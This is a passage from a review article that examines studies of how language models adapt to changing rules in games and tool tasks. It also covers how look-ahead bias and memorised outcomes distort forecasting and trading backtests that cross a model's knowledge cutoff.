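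People are not an ideal standard for lose-shift, because a good player should often stay with the same planet after a single loss. Suppose a player is 90 per cent sure that E is currently the better planet and V the worse. A loss on E is four times as likely if the player is wrong, so one loss lowers the odds in favour of E from 9:1 to 9:4, which is still 69 per cent. A second loss lowers them to 9:16, or 36 per cent, and the player should switch. People changed planets after about half of their losses, which may be too often, while DeepSeek's rate of less than 4 per cent is clearly too low.

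### Doing worse than a player who never switches

The total number of wins also needs a baseline. Choosing at random wins 125 times on average, because the two planets' chances of winning always average one half. A player who always knew the state and chose the better planet would win about 175 times. A player who never switches planets would win only about 100 to 115 times under the fixed schedule, because the state in which their planet is better ends after seven to ten trials, while the opposite state lasts 16.

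By this standard, people and the two better models did only modestly well. DeepSeek's 84 wins in the fixed schedule are fewer than it would have got by always choosing the same planet, so it must have changed planets, mostly at the wrong times. The study's measure of expected losses implies that DeepSeek chose wrongly in about 13 or 14 trials of each stretch in which one planet was better, and such a stretch lasts at most 16 trials. Most likely, it reacted so late that the state had often changed again.

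Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that unpredictable changes made all three models more rigid, since perseveration was higher in the random schedule. But their measure also counts some correct choices. In the fixed schedule, the new better planet is always different from the previous one. In the random schedule, a quarter of the changes lead through the tie state back to the same planet, so a player who stays with it is right. The counts also seem to continue into later states, because DeepSeek's averages are above 16 trials, the maximum length of a state. If Gemini's perseveration after real reversals was the same in both schedules, correct runs of about 18 trials when the same planet returned would explain its whole increase.

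The researchers also fitted a simple learning model to the choices. In this model, each planet has a value that moves part of the way towards 1 after a win or −1 after a loss. After a loss, the value moved about 3 per cent of the way for DeepSeek, 11 or 12 per cent for GPT-5.2, 26 per cent for Gemini and 76 per cent for people. After one loss, a planet valued at 0.6 would fall to 0.55 for DeepSeek, 0.18 for Gemini and −0.61 for people.

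On this model, DeepSeek persisted because it learned almost nothing from losses. Gemini learned from losses, but it nearly always chose the planet with the higher value, even when the difference was small. These explanations, however, depend on the form of the model. When the researchers also let each outcome change the value of the planet that was not chosen, Gemini's step after a loss fell to about 15 per cent.

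### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice during a session of up to 90 turns. For each change, a matching run continued from the same point without the change. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so an agent scores 1 only if it never calls any other group.

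DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.82 when the second group kept working, 0.41 when the first group started working again in its place, and 0.38 when a new group took over. Either change therefore cut its score by about half. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28, 0.27 and 0.14 in the same three conditions. Its score was low even without a change because it habitually called several groups in the same turn. This wasted calls, but GPT-5.5 still completed 87 per cent of turns after the new group took over, compared with 66 per cent for DeepSeek. The scores after the change, taken alone, would misleadingly make GPT-5.5 look more rigid than DeepSeek.

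Ye then instructed the models to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction contained no information about which tools worked, so both models could already recognise a failure and respond to it, but did not do so consistently by default. It hardly helped Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which may have lacked the ability or not followed the instruction.

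### Recognising a strategy and continuing it

Adapting to a new rule also requires working out what it is. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed seven model configurations between 100 and 1,000 rounds of Rock–Paper–Scissors and asked them to identify each player's strategy. The prompt listed 19 possible strategies, 16 of which choose every move independently with fixed probabilities. The other three react to the opponent's last move by copying it, playing the move that beats it or playing the move that loses to it.

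The record contained enough evidence to identify every player. A short statistical program calculated the probability of the observed moves under each strategy, chose the strategy that gave the highest probability, and was right every time, even with 100 rounds. The language models made many mistakes, and on average all seven were worse at recognising the reactive strategies.

Longer records did not help, and they often made the models worse. GPT-4.1 identified 70 per cent of reactive players from 100 rounds but 42 per cent from 1,000. For players with fixed probabilities, its accuracy fell from 87 to 66 per cent. Difficulty with counting could explain the decline for fixed-probability players, because some of them differ only in how often they choose each move. It is a poor explanation for the decline for reactive players, because a few rounds are enough to recognise a player who copies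 the opponent's previous move. A player who picks moves at random would match that move ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts.

In another experiment, the models had to name the strategies and then continue the game for 1,000 rounds. A model can match the frequency of each move without identifying the strategies. For example, a player who copies an opponent that plays Rock half the time will also play Rock about half the time, so a model could mistake the copier for a player who prefers Rock and still produce a continuation with the right proportions. In 42 per cent of 282 wrong identifications, the proportions were almost exactly right.

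To test whether errors accumulated, the researchers also gave the models the true record up to each round and asked only for the next move. The table shows how often the models followed the reactive player's rule. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Strategy correctly identified | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
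| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 66.7% | 52.5% |

The two weaker configurations got about a third of the moves wrong even when they had named the right strategy and the record contained none of their own errors. Their main difficulty was therefore applying the rule, not self-conditioning. In the free continuations, rule-following fell at most slightly in the early rounds and then levelled off, which also suggests accumulated errors were not the main problem.

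### Predicting from the last one to eight letters

The same researchers then tested the models without an opponent or a familiar game. A program generated sequences of the letters A, B and C in which the probabilities for the next letter depended on the last one, two, four or eight letters. The models received up to 2,048 letters and had to continue the sequence. Some prompts also included the rule with all its probabilities.

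The comparison was an *n-gram estimator*, a program that counts what has followed each short string of letters. In the sequence A B A C A B A B, the letter A is followed by B three times and by C once. Using only the last letter, the estimator therefore continues an A with B 75 per cent of the time and with C 25 per cent. Using the last two letters, it continues the sequence with A, because the sequence ends in AB and A followed both earlier occurrences of AB. If the last two letters form a pair that has not occurred before, such as BC, the estimator *backs off* and uses only the last letter. It then predicts A, because A followed the only earlier C.

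The researchers scored the continuations in two ways. The first score measures how much better the true rule explains the continuation than the overall letter frequencies do. The second measures how far the probabilities in the continuation diverge from the true ones. A model that always wrote B after A in the example would do well on the first score but badly on the second, because it would never write C.

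When the next letter depended on the last one to four letters, the models usually made some use of the context, and some did better than the estimator on the first score. When it depended on the last eight, most models' scores fell sharply, and for several models, letter frequencies alone explained the continuation better than the true rule did. The estimator stayed fairly stable and had the lowest divergence of all. Neither giving the models the rule nor giving them a longer sequence consistently helped.

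The estimator succeeded at eight letters even though, as the researchers acknowledge, it did not recover the full rule. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible strings of eight letters, and a sequence of 2,048 letters contains fewer than a third of them, so the estimator must often have fallen back on shorter strings. The models lacked a similarly sensible way to use incomplete evidence.

Telling the model the rule is also of limited help, because a complete table for the previous eight letters has 6,561 rows, and the model must find the right row and make a random choice for every letter it writes. Failure could come from the size of the table or from poor random choices. Testing a short rule that reaches equally far back, such as "repeat the letter from eight places ago", would show whether looking back is itself the problem.

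### Noticing, believing and acting

A wrong move can come from a wrong belief about the rule or from a failure to act on a correct belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these two causes in three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B). In their simplest games, the model and its opponent each choose A or B, the payoffs are random numbers, and the opponent plays A with a fixed but hidden probability.

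The researchers asked the models to estimate hidden facts such as this probability. They also trained *probes*, simple formulas that predict a hidden fact from the model's internal activity. There were five tests, including a card game and a word game, and the probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of them. A model can therefore contain information that it does not report when asked.

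Both kinds of estimate followed Bayes' rule less closely as games went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 63 per cent of the time and another 28 per cent. Each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20. In Llama, the probe's estimates changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. The probe itself may cause part of this decline, because after 20 rounds the odds should typically be well over 100 to one, and further evidence may barely change its estimates.

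To turn a belief into a move in these games, a model only has to multiply each payoff by the probability of the opponent's move and pick the option with the higher total. If the models had done this with the probes' estimates, they would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's actual play achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random moves.

The probe is imperfect evidence of what a model believed. A similar formula that used only the raw record of the game predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well, so the probe may partly have read out stored moves that the model had never combined into an estimate. But the models also earned less than they would have by acting on their own stated estimates. This is better evidence of a failure to act on an estimate, because the models had evidently formed the ones they stated.

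The gap is narrower in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its own stated estimate would have raised the payoff in 8.5 per cent of games with two moves and 28.1 per cent of games with three. Reasoning slowed the decline in how well GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 updated their estimates.

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the models failed at both stages. They often misidentified the strategy, and some chose wrong moves even after identifying it. In Ye's experiment, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro seem to have failed mainly at acting, since telling them what to do after a failure largely solved the problem. The planet experiment doesn't show at which stage DeepSeek-V3.2 failed. It may have overlooked its losses, dismissed them as bad luck, or concluded that the other planet was better and repeated its last letter anyway. Asking the model on every trial how likely each planet was to win would help distinguish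 these possibilities.

### New rules and old habits

In most of these experiments, as in the running-total task, a random process generated the outcomes, payoffs or sequences, so recall of specific answers explains neither success nor failure well. A learned policy is harder to rule out, because a model could have picked up the rule "repeat whatever just won" from many descriptions of games, investments and experiments, and could apply it to any pair of options. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that success in an interactive task may come from recognising the type of task or retrieving a near duplicate, and asks for evidence that behaviour changes after the environment does.

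Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama favoured the letter A. When A was the better move according to the probe, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 per cent, but when B was better, it gave B a much lower probability. Listing B first did not change this, so the preference was for the letter and not the position. Random payoffs give no reason to favour A, so the preference must have come from training, and it affected play in games that the model had never seen.

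Training on a similar task does not guarantee that a model will adapt either. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, including a task in which the better option changed several times. In a version where it changed only once, after 50 trials, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the new better option, and in some runs not at all. It may have learned the pattern of the original task too narrowly, though large random variation between runs would produce much the same results.

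A better test for a win-stay habit would make staying after a win the wrong choice, for example by having each win use up some of the planet's gold. A model that learns from the record should start switching after wins within a few dozen trials, while one that relies on the habit would keep returning to the planet where it had just won.

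## Replaying real events before and after the knowledge cutoff

A model may already know the outcomes in a replay of real events, unlike in the reversal game, where chance decided them. Researchers can test for this by comparing replays of events from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model cannot have read about the later events.

### A trade with a remembered outcome

Traders often evaluate a strategy with a *backtest*, which calculates what it would have earned on past data. *Look-ahead bias* arises when the strategy uses information that nobody had at the time. With a language model, that information can come from the weights, even if the prompt contains only old news.

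On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a US government loan of 765 million dollars to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318 per cent at one point the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the shares went up or down. The model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99 per cent. In a backtest with the real headline, it would have bought the shares and made a large profit. A careful reader of the headline might have bought them too, so the profit would not show whether the model had read the news well or remembered the result.

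In a long replay that crosses the cutoff, this bias can be mistaken for reasoning that gets worse as the model's history grows. A model might trade well through 2023 and badly in 2024 only because it remembers outcomes from 2023 but not from 2024. Starting the replay a year later would help to distinguish the two causes, because a decline caused by length should also come a year later, while one caused by a lack of remembered outcomes should stay at the cutoff.

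### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in mid-2021 and in the second half of 2024, and their total returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower in the later period. The researchers chose periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount (13.8 and 13.4 per cent), but the best shares may not have been equally easy to pick in both.

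Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents on 598 earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Given only the ticker and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of the share price for 59.2 per cent of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3 per cent after it. Recalling the outcome of one in eight of the earlier announcements would be enough to produce this difference. The difference could also be chance, because its standard error is at least 4 percentage points with only 598 announcements in total.

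An agent based on Google's Gemini, which was also given news and prices, earned 32.6 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. But buying before every announcement earned 18.1 basis points on average, almost all of it in 2020. If the three years had the same number of announcements and this rule broke even in the other two, it would have earned about 27 basis points over 2020 and 2022 together. Most of the agent's profit before the cutoff could therefore have come from one good year. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that comparing scores before and after the cutoff cannot by itself separate leaked knowledge from skill.

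Forecasting questions allow a better check on whether the world became harder to predict, because people and models with different cutoffs can answer the same questions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They graded each forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on questions settled before the earliest model cutoff and 0.24 on questions settled after the latest. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later questions were barely harder for people.

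Questions settled in the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both. A general rise in difficulty would not explain this gap, because it would have affected both models. DeepSeek may have memorised the outcomes, but its training data also included the news that led up to them, which would help any forecaster.

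Cutoffs are also less precise than these comparisons assume. According to *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date its developer reports. *LiveOption* (2026) tested eight models on market data from 2025. Four had no reported cutoff, one had a cutoff during 2025, and another had a cutoff in January 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

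If the real cutoff is earlier than the reported one, a before-and-after comparison treats some events missing from the training data as seen. If it is later, the comparison treats some seen events as unseen. Either error makes the two groups of events more alike, which tends to hide memorisation. But in a test that uses only events after the reported cutoff, a later real cutoff would inflate the scores.

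### Measuring what a model remembers

Gao and colleagues measured recall for each company and day instead of relying on a reported date. Their prompt let the model answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and they defined recall as the total probability of "up" and "down". For days between 2012 and 2023, Llama's recall was at least 0.95 in about 23 per cent of cases. In 2024, after the model's cutoff, recall was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases.

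They then modelled the forecast that Llama makes from a headline X as

forecast = μ(X) + γLε

where μ(X) is the return that a perfect reader of the headline would expect, and ε is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted. L is recall, and γ is the extent to which the model uses what it recalls. With no recall, the forecast misses the whole of ε. If γ is 1 and L is 0.5, it misses only half of ε, and its average squared error falls to a quarter. Memorisation should therefore make forecasts more informative on days that the model recalls well.

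In 91,357 headlines from before the cutoff, a rating one step higher from Llama (good instead of neutral, for example) went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. In a second test, which used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending, the corresponding increase was about 12 per cent.

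This method compares days within the same period, so the world becoming less predictable after the cutoff cannot explain the result. But recall was highest in 2020, when companies received unusually heavy coverage, and headlines may have moved prices more on days with heavy coverage. The extra effect disappeared in 2024. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation, but it is weak support because recall was almost zero throughout 2024, so there were no well-remembered days to compare with the others.

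### Hiding names and dates

Wang also had every agent make each decision "blind", with an alias for the company, no dates and rescaled prices. The Gemini agent made its large profit only when it saw the names. This is better evidence of memorisation than the before-and-after comparison, because the named and blind decisions concerned the same announcements, so a good year cannot explain the difference. A model can also use a name to draw on legitimate knowledge about a company, but that knowledge should have remained useful after the cutoff, when the agent lost money despite seeing the names.

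Hiding the dates alone can have little effect. *MemTrial* (2026) compared portfolios chosen by language models with one that split the money equally between the available assets. With dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat the equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 afterwards. With dates shown, it led by 0.08 before the cutoff and trailed by 0.08 afterwards. Because the model still did better before the cutoff when dates were hidden, it may have recognised the period from the data, or that period may have suited its strategy.

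*Fake Date Tests* (2026) compares models' forecasts of the US economy from the same statistics under real and false dates. With data from May 2021, every model predicted higher growth when given the real date. Few of the models' written explanations that the researchers checked mentioned later events. Still, a forecaster in May 2021 would have known that the economy was recovering from the pandemic, so the real date provided legitimate information as well as a cue for recall.

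Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that once a model has seen the outcomes, any forecast it makes is consistent with both skill and memory, so no analysis of those forecasts can establish how well it would have predicted the outcomes without having seen them. They also report that masking does not solve the problem.

### Changing the evidence or the training

If a model is repeating a remembered outcome, changing the evidence should not change its answer. Li, Zeng and colleagues took 30 important dates for each of ten well-known shares and altered the inputs to their five agents, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing past prices with random ones. Between 69 and 82 per cent of the agents' predictions did not change.

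The researchers attribute this to memorisation, but an agent that always recommends buying would keep all its predictions without remembering anything. Some of the changes may also have been too small to justify a different answer. All the dates were before GPT-4o's cutoff, so there is no baseline for how often the agents ignore evidence when they have no outcome to recall. Making the same changes to events after the cutoff would provide one.

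Changing what a model has learned gives a more direct test. Li, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022. Its accuracy on the first half of 2022, which the training data covered, rose from 51.6 to 72.2 per cent, but its accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. The test events were the same before and after fine-tuning, so an easier period cannot explain the rise. Training on past outcomes can therefore greatly increase a model's accuracy on those outcomes while making it worse at forecasting.

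### Telling a model to forget

The easiest safeguard to apply is an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues told their nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap between questions settled before and after the cutoffs. Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference.

Some reasoning traces referred to events that happened after the forecast date. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 per cent on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession, which they did only in 2023. But about 98 per cent of the traces contained no such reference, and the models still did much better on the older questions. The absence of such references is therefore poor evidence that a model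 made its forecast without relying on memory.

But the remaining gap probably overstates the leakage. The older questions were settled by early 2024, at most about 15 months after the date in the instruction, and the newer ones in 2025, at least two years after it. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly should do worse on the newer questions, because it would have to forecast further ahead. The human scores do not correct for this, because people made their forecasts soon after each question opened.

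### Whether models understand chronology

An instruction to ignore later events can work only if the model can identify which events came later, and its memory for dates may be too vague to do so. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models could recall which song had replaced another at the top of the charts, but not exactly when it happened.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether models can order events that they can date correctly. Before each test, they asked the model for the year of every event and kept only the events it dated correctly. GPT-4.1 then sorted shuffled lists of twentieth-century events, with 20 trials at each list length.

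| Events in list | Lists in exactly the right order | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Both correlations compare the model's order with the true one and equal 1 when the two match perfectly. Spearman's is based on how far each item is from its correct place, and Kendall's on how many pairs are in the right order. Both can stay high when exact matches disappear, because a single mistake rules out an exact match but hardly lowers the correlation. Swapping two neighbours in a list of 20 lowers Spearman's correlation only to 0.998. A Kendall correlation of 0.87 means that about 12 of the 190 pairs in such a list are in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 was therefore roughly right about the order of events, but it made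 enough small mistakes to let some later events through a strict date filter.

The results for US presidents look more like recall. The researchers excluded Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms were not consecutive, leaving 43 names. GPT-4.1 put only 10 per cent of random lists of 20 presidents in exactly the right order. Given all 43, it ordered them almost perfectly, but in 95 per cent of trials it added presidents who were not on the list. These can only have been Cleveland and Trump. The model seems to have recited the standard list instead of sorting the names in the prompt.

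Filtering was harder than sorting. When the models had to pick out the 15 presidents born in Ohio or Virginia before sorting them, GPT-4.1 never chose the right set in 100 attempts. It wrongly included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore every time, although the order of the names changed, so these errors were not random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right set twice without extended thinking and 98 times with it. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort was right every time.

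Extended reasoning improved sorting just as much. Claude with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium or high effort sorted presidents perfectly at every length, while GPT-5 at minimal effort failed on longer lists much as GPT-4.1 did. However, when the researchers supplied the 15 presidents from Ohio and Virginia, Claude put them in exactly the right order in only 82 per cent of trials.

The third task was to spot anachronisms, and only GPT-4.1 attempted it. It was more than 90 per cent accurate at judging whether a president could have used a certain technology while in office, but it wrongly answered that Barack Obama could have used generative AI. It did worse when comparing several lifetimes at once. Given six groups at a time, each made up of people who had all been alive at the same time, it recognised this overlap for 87 per cent of pairs but only 62 per cent of groups of four.

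Confusion about dates may not be the main reason that instructions to forget fail. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, the three models trained for reasoning had a larger remaining gap (0.086) than the other six (0.064). If the reasoning models are also the best at chronology, they could tell which events to exclude but still benefited from knowing them.

### FutureSim and three months of real news

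Replaying events from after the cutoff avoids the need to make a model forget the outcomes. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 330 questions based on Al Jazeera articles, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister. The answers became known between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the reported cutoffs of the five models tested. Each simulation began on 24 December 2025. The agents could search about 7.1 million older articles, and another 244,000 arrived day by day. They could revise any open forecast before moving to the next day, and they learned the answers as questions closed.

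The search results had to exclude information from after the simulated date. In an early version with a commercial search tool, an agent searched on a simulated 30 January for the favourites in an Olympic ski race. The tool returned a page dated 9 January that already listed the medal winners from 8 February, because somebody had updated the page without changing its date. The researchers therefore switched to a fixed archive of news articles.

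GPT-5.5 did best, but its top answer was right for only 24.8 per cent of questions. An agent could list up to five answers to each question and give each a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the correct answer, its score for the question is

S = 2p − Σpᵢ²

where the sum covers all the answers it listed. Certainty scores 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and making no forecast scores 0. If an agent is well calibrated, meaning that its answers prove right as often as its probabilities imply, its expected score is Σpᵢ². This cannot be negative, however hard the questions are.

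The three open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus) had negative average scores when run in their recommended software, so they were overconfident, and the difficulty of the questions does not explain this. Their scores were positive in the researchers' own software, which gave them forecasting guidance and made them update their notes before each new day. At least part of the problem was therefore how the recommended software organised the task.

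GPT-5.5's score was positive, but the researchers considered it overconfident too, because it gave at least 75 per cent to its top answer in 9.1 per cent of the questions it got wrong, or about 23 questions. At that level of confidence, a calibrated forecaster would be right at least three times as often as it was wrong, which here means about 68 right answers. GPT-5.5 gave only about 82 right answers at all levels of confidence combined, so the researchers are probably correct, but checking this would require a full count of right and wrong answers by confidence level.

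### Memory, search and bad starting points

GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 24.8 to 17.9 per cent when no new articles arrived during the simulation, so it was using the news. Its accuracy reached 31.2 per cent when the researchers asked each question separately, one day before the answer became known. That figure roughly halved when a single search based on the question's title replaced the agent's own series of searches.

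The same news was available in both cases, so the gap between 24.8 and 31.2 per cent may mean that working through events in sequence made the model's forecasts worse. But the model also handled each separate question on its own, whereas during the simulation it had to choose which of hundreds of forecasts to revisit.

Goel and colleagues isolated the effect of earlier forecasts more clearly in another experiment, which started all five models from the poor initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus and used the improved software. None reached a score of zero by the end, although the stronger models had scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts. The news was the same, and the agents could see that the inherited forecasts were scoring badly. This is temporal instability, because their final beliefs depended on a starting point that the evidence gave them good reason to abandon.

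All three models in that test did worse when they could not keep notes. With notes, agents were less likely to change a sound forecast after a search found only weak evidence. But they sometimes treated their own earlier explanations as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. The researchers call this self-conditioning, as in the running-total task.

If the reported cutoffs are right, recalled outcomes cannot explain these faults. Giving the models the questions without the news, in a recall test like that of Gao and colleagues, could check whether they recall the outcomes. This would be most useful for GPT-5.5, the only model whose forecasts already scored above zero on the first day.

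### Newer tests

In a later trading test, none of Wang's agents made reliable profits on events from July 2026 onwards, after every model's cutoff. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, ran a larger replay called Bench to the Future 3 between June and August 2026, with 2,386 questions and a fixed archive of web pages. The company's own agent came first, with an average error score of 0.116 (lower is better). This score cannot be compared with the FutureSim results because the questions and scoring differ. The fixed archive also does not prevent a model with a late cutoff from reproducing answers from its training data.

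ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes, avoids that risk by asking only about events that have not happened yet. But researchers have to wait for the answers and cannot rerun the same months with the news in a different order or with a shorter memory. A replay allows such experiments, but only until newer models have learned its outcomes in training. FutureSim's questions could still be useful then. If a model trained on news from early 2026 answered them much better than an equally capable model with an earlier cutoff, the difference would show how much its knowledge of that period helped.
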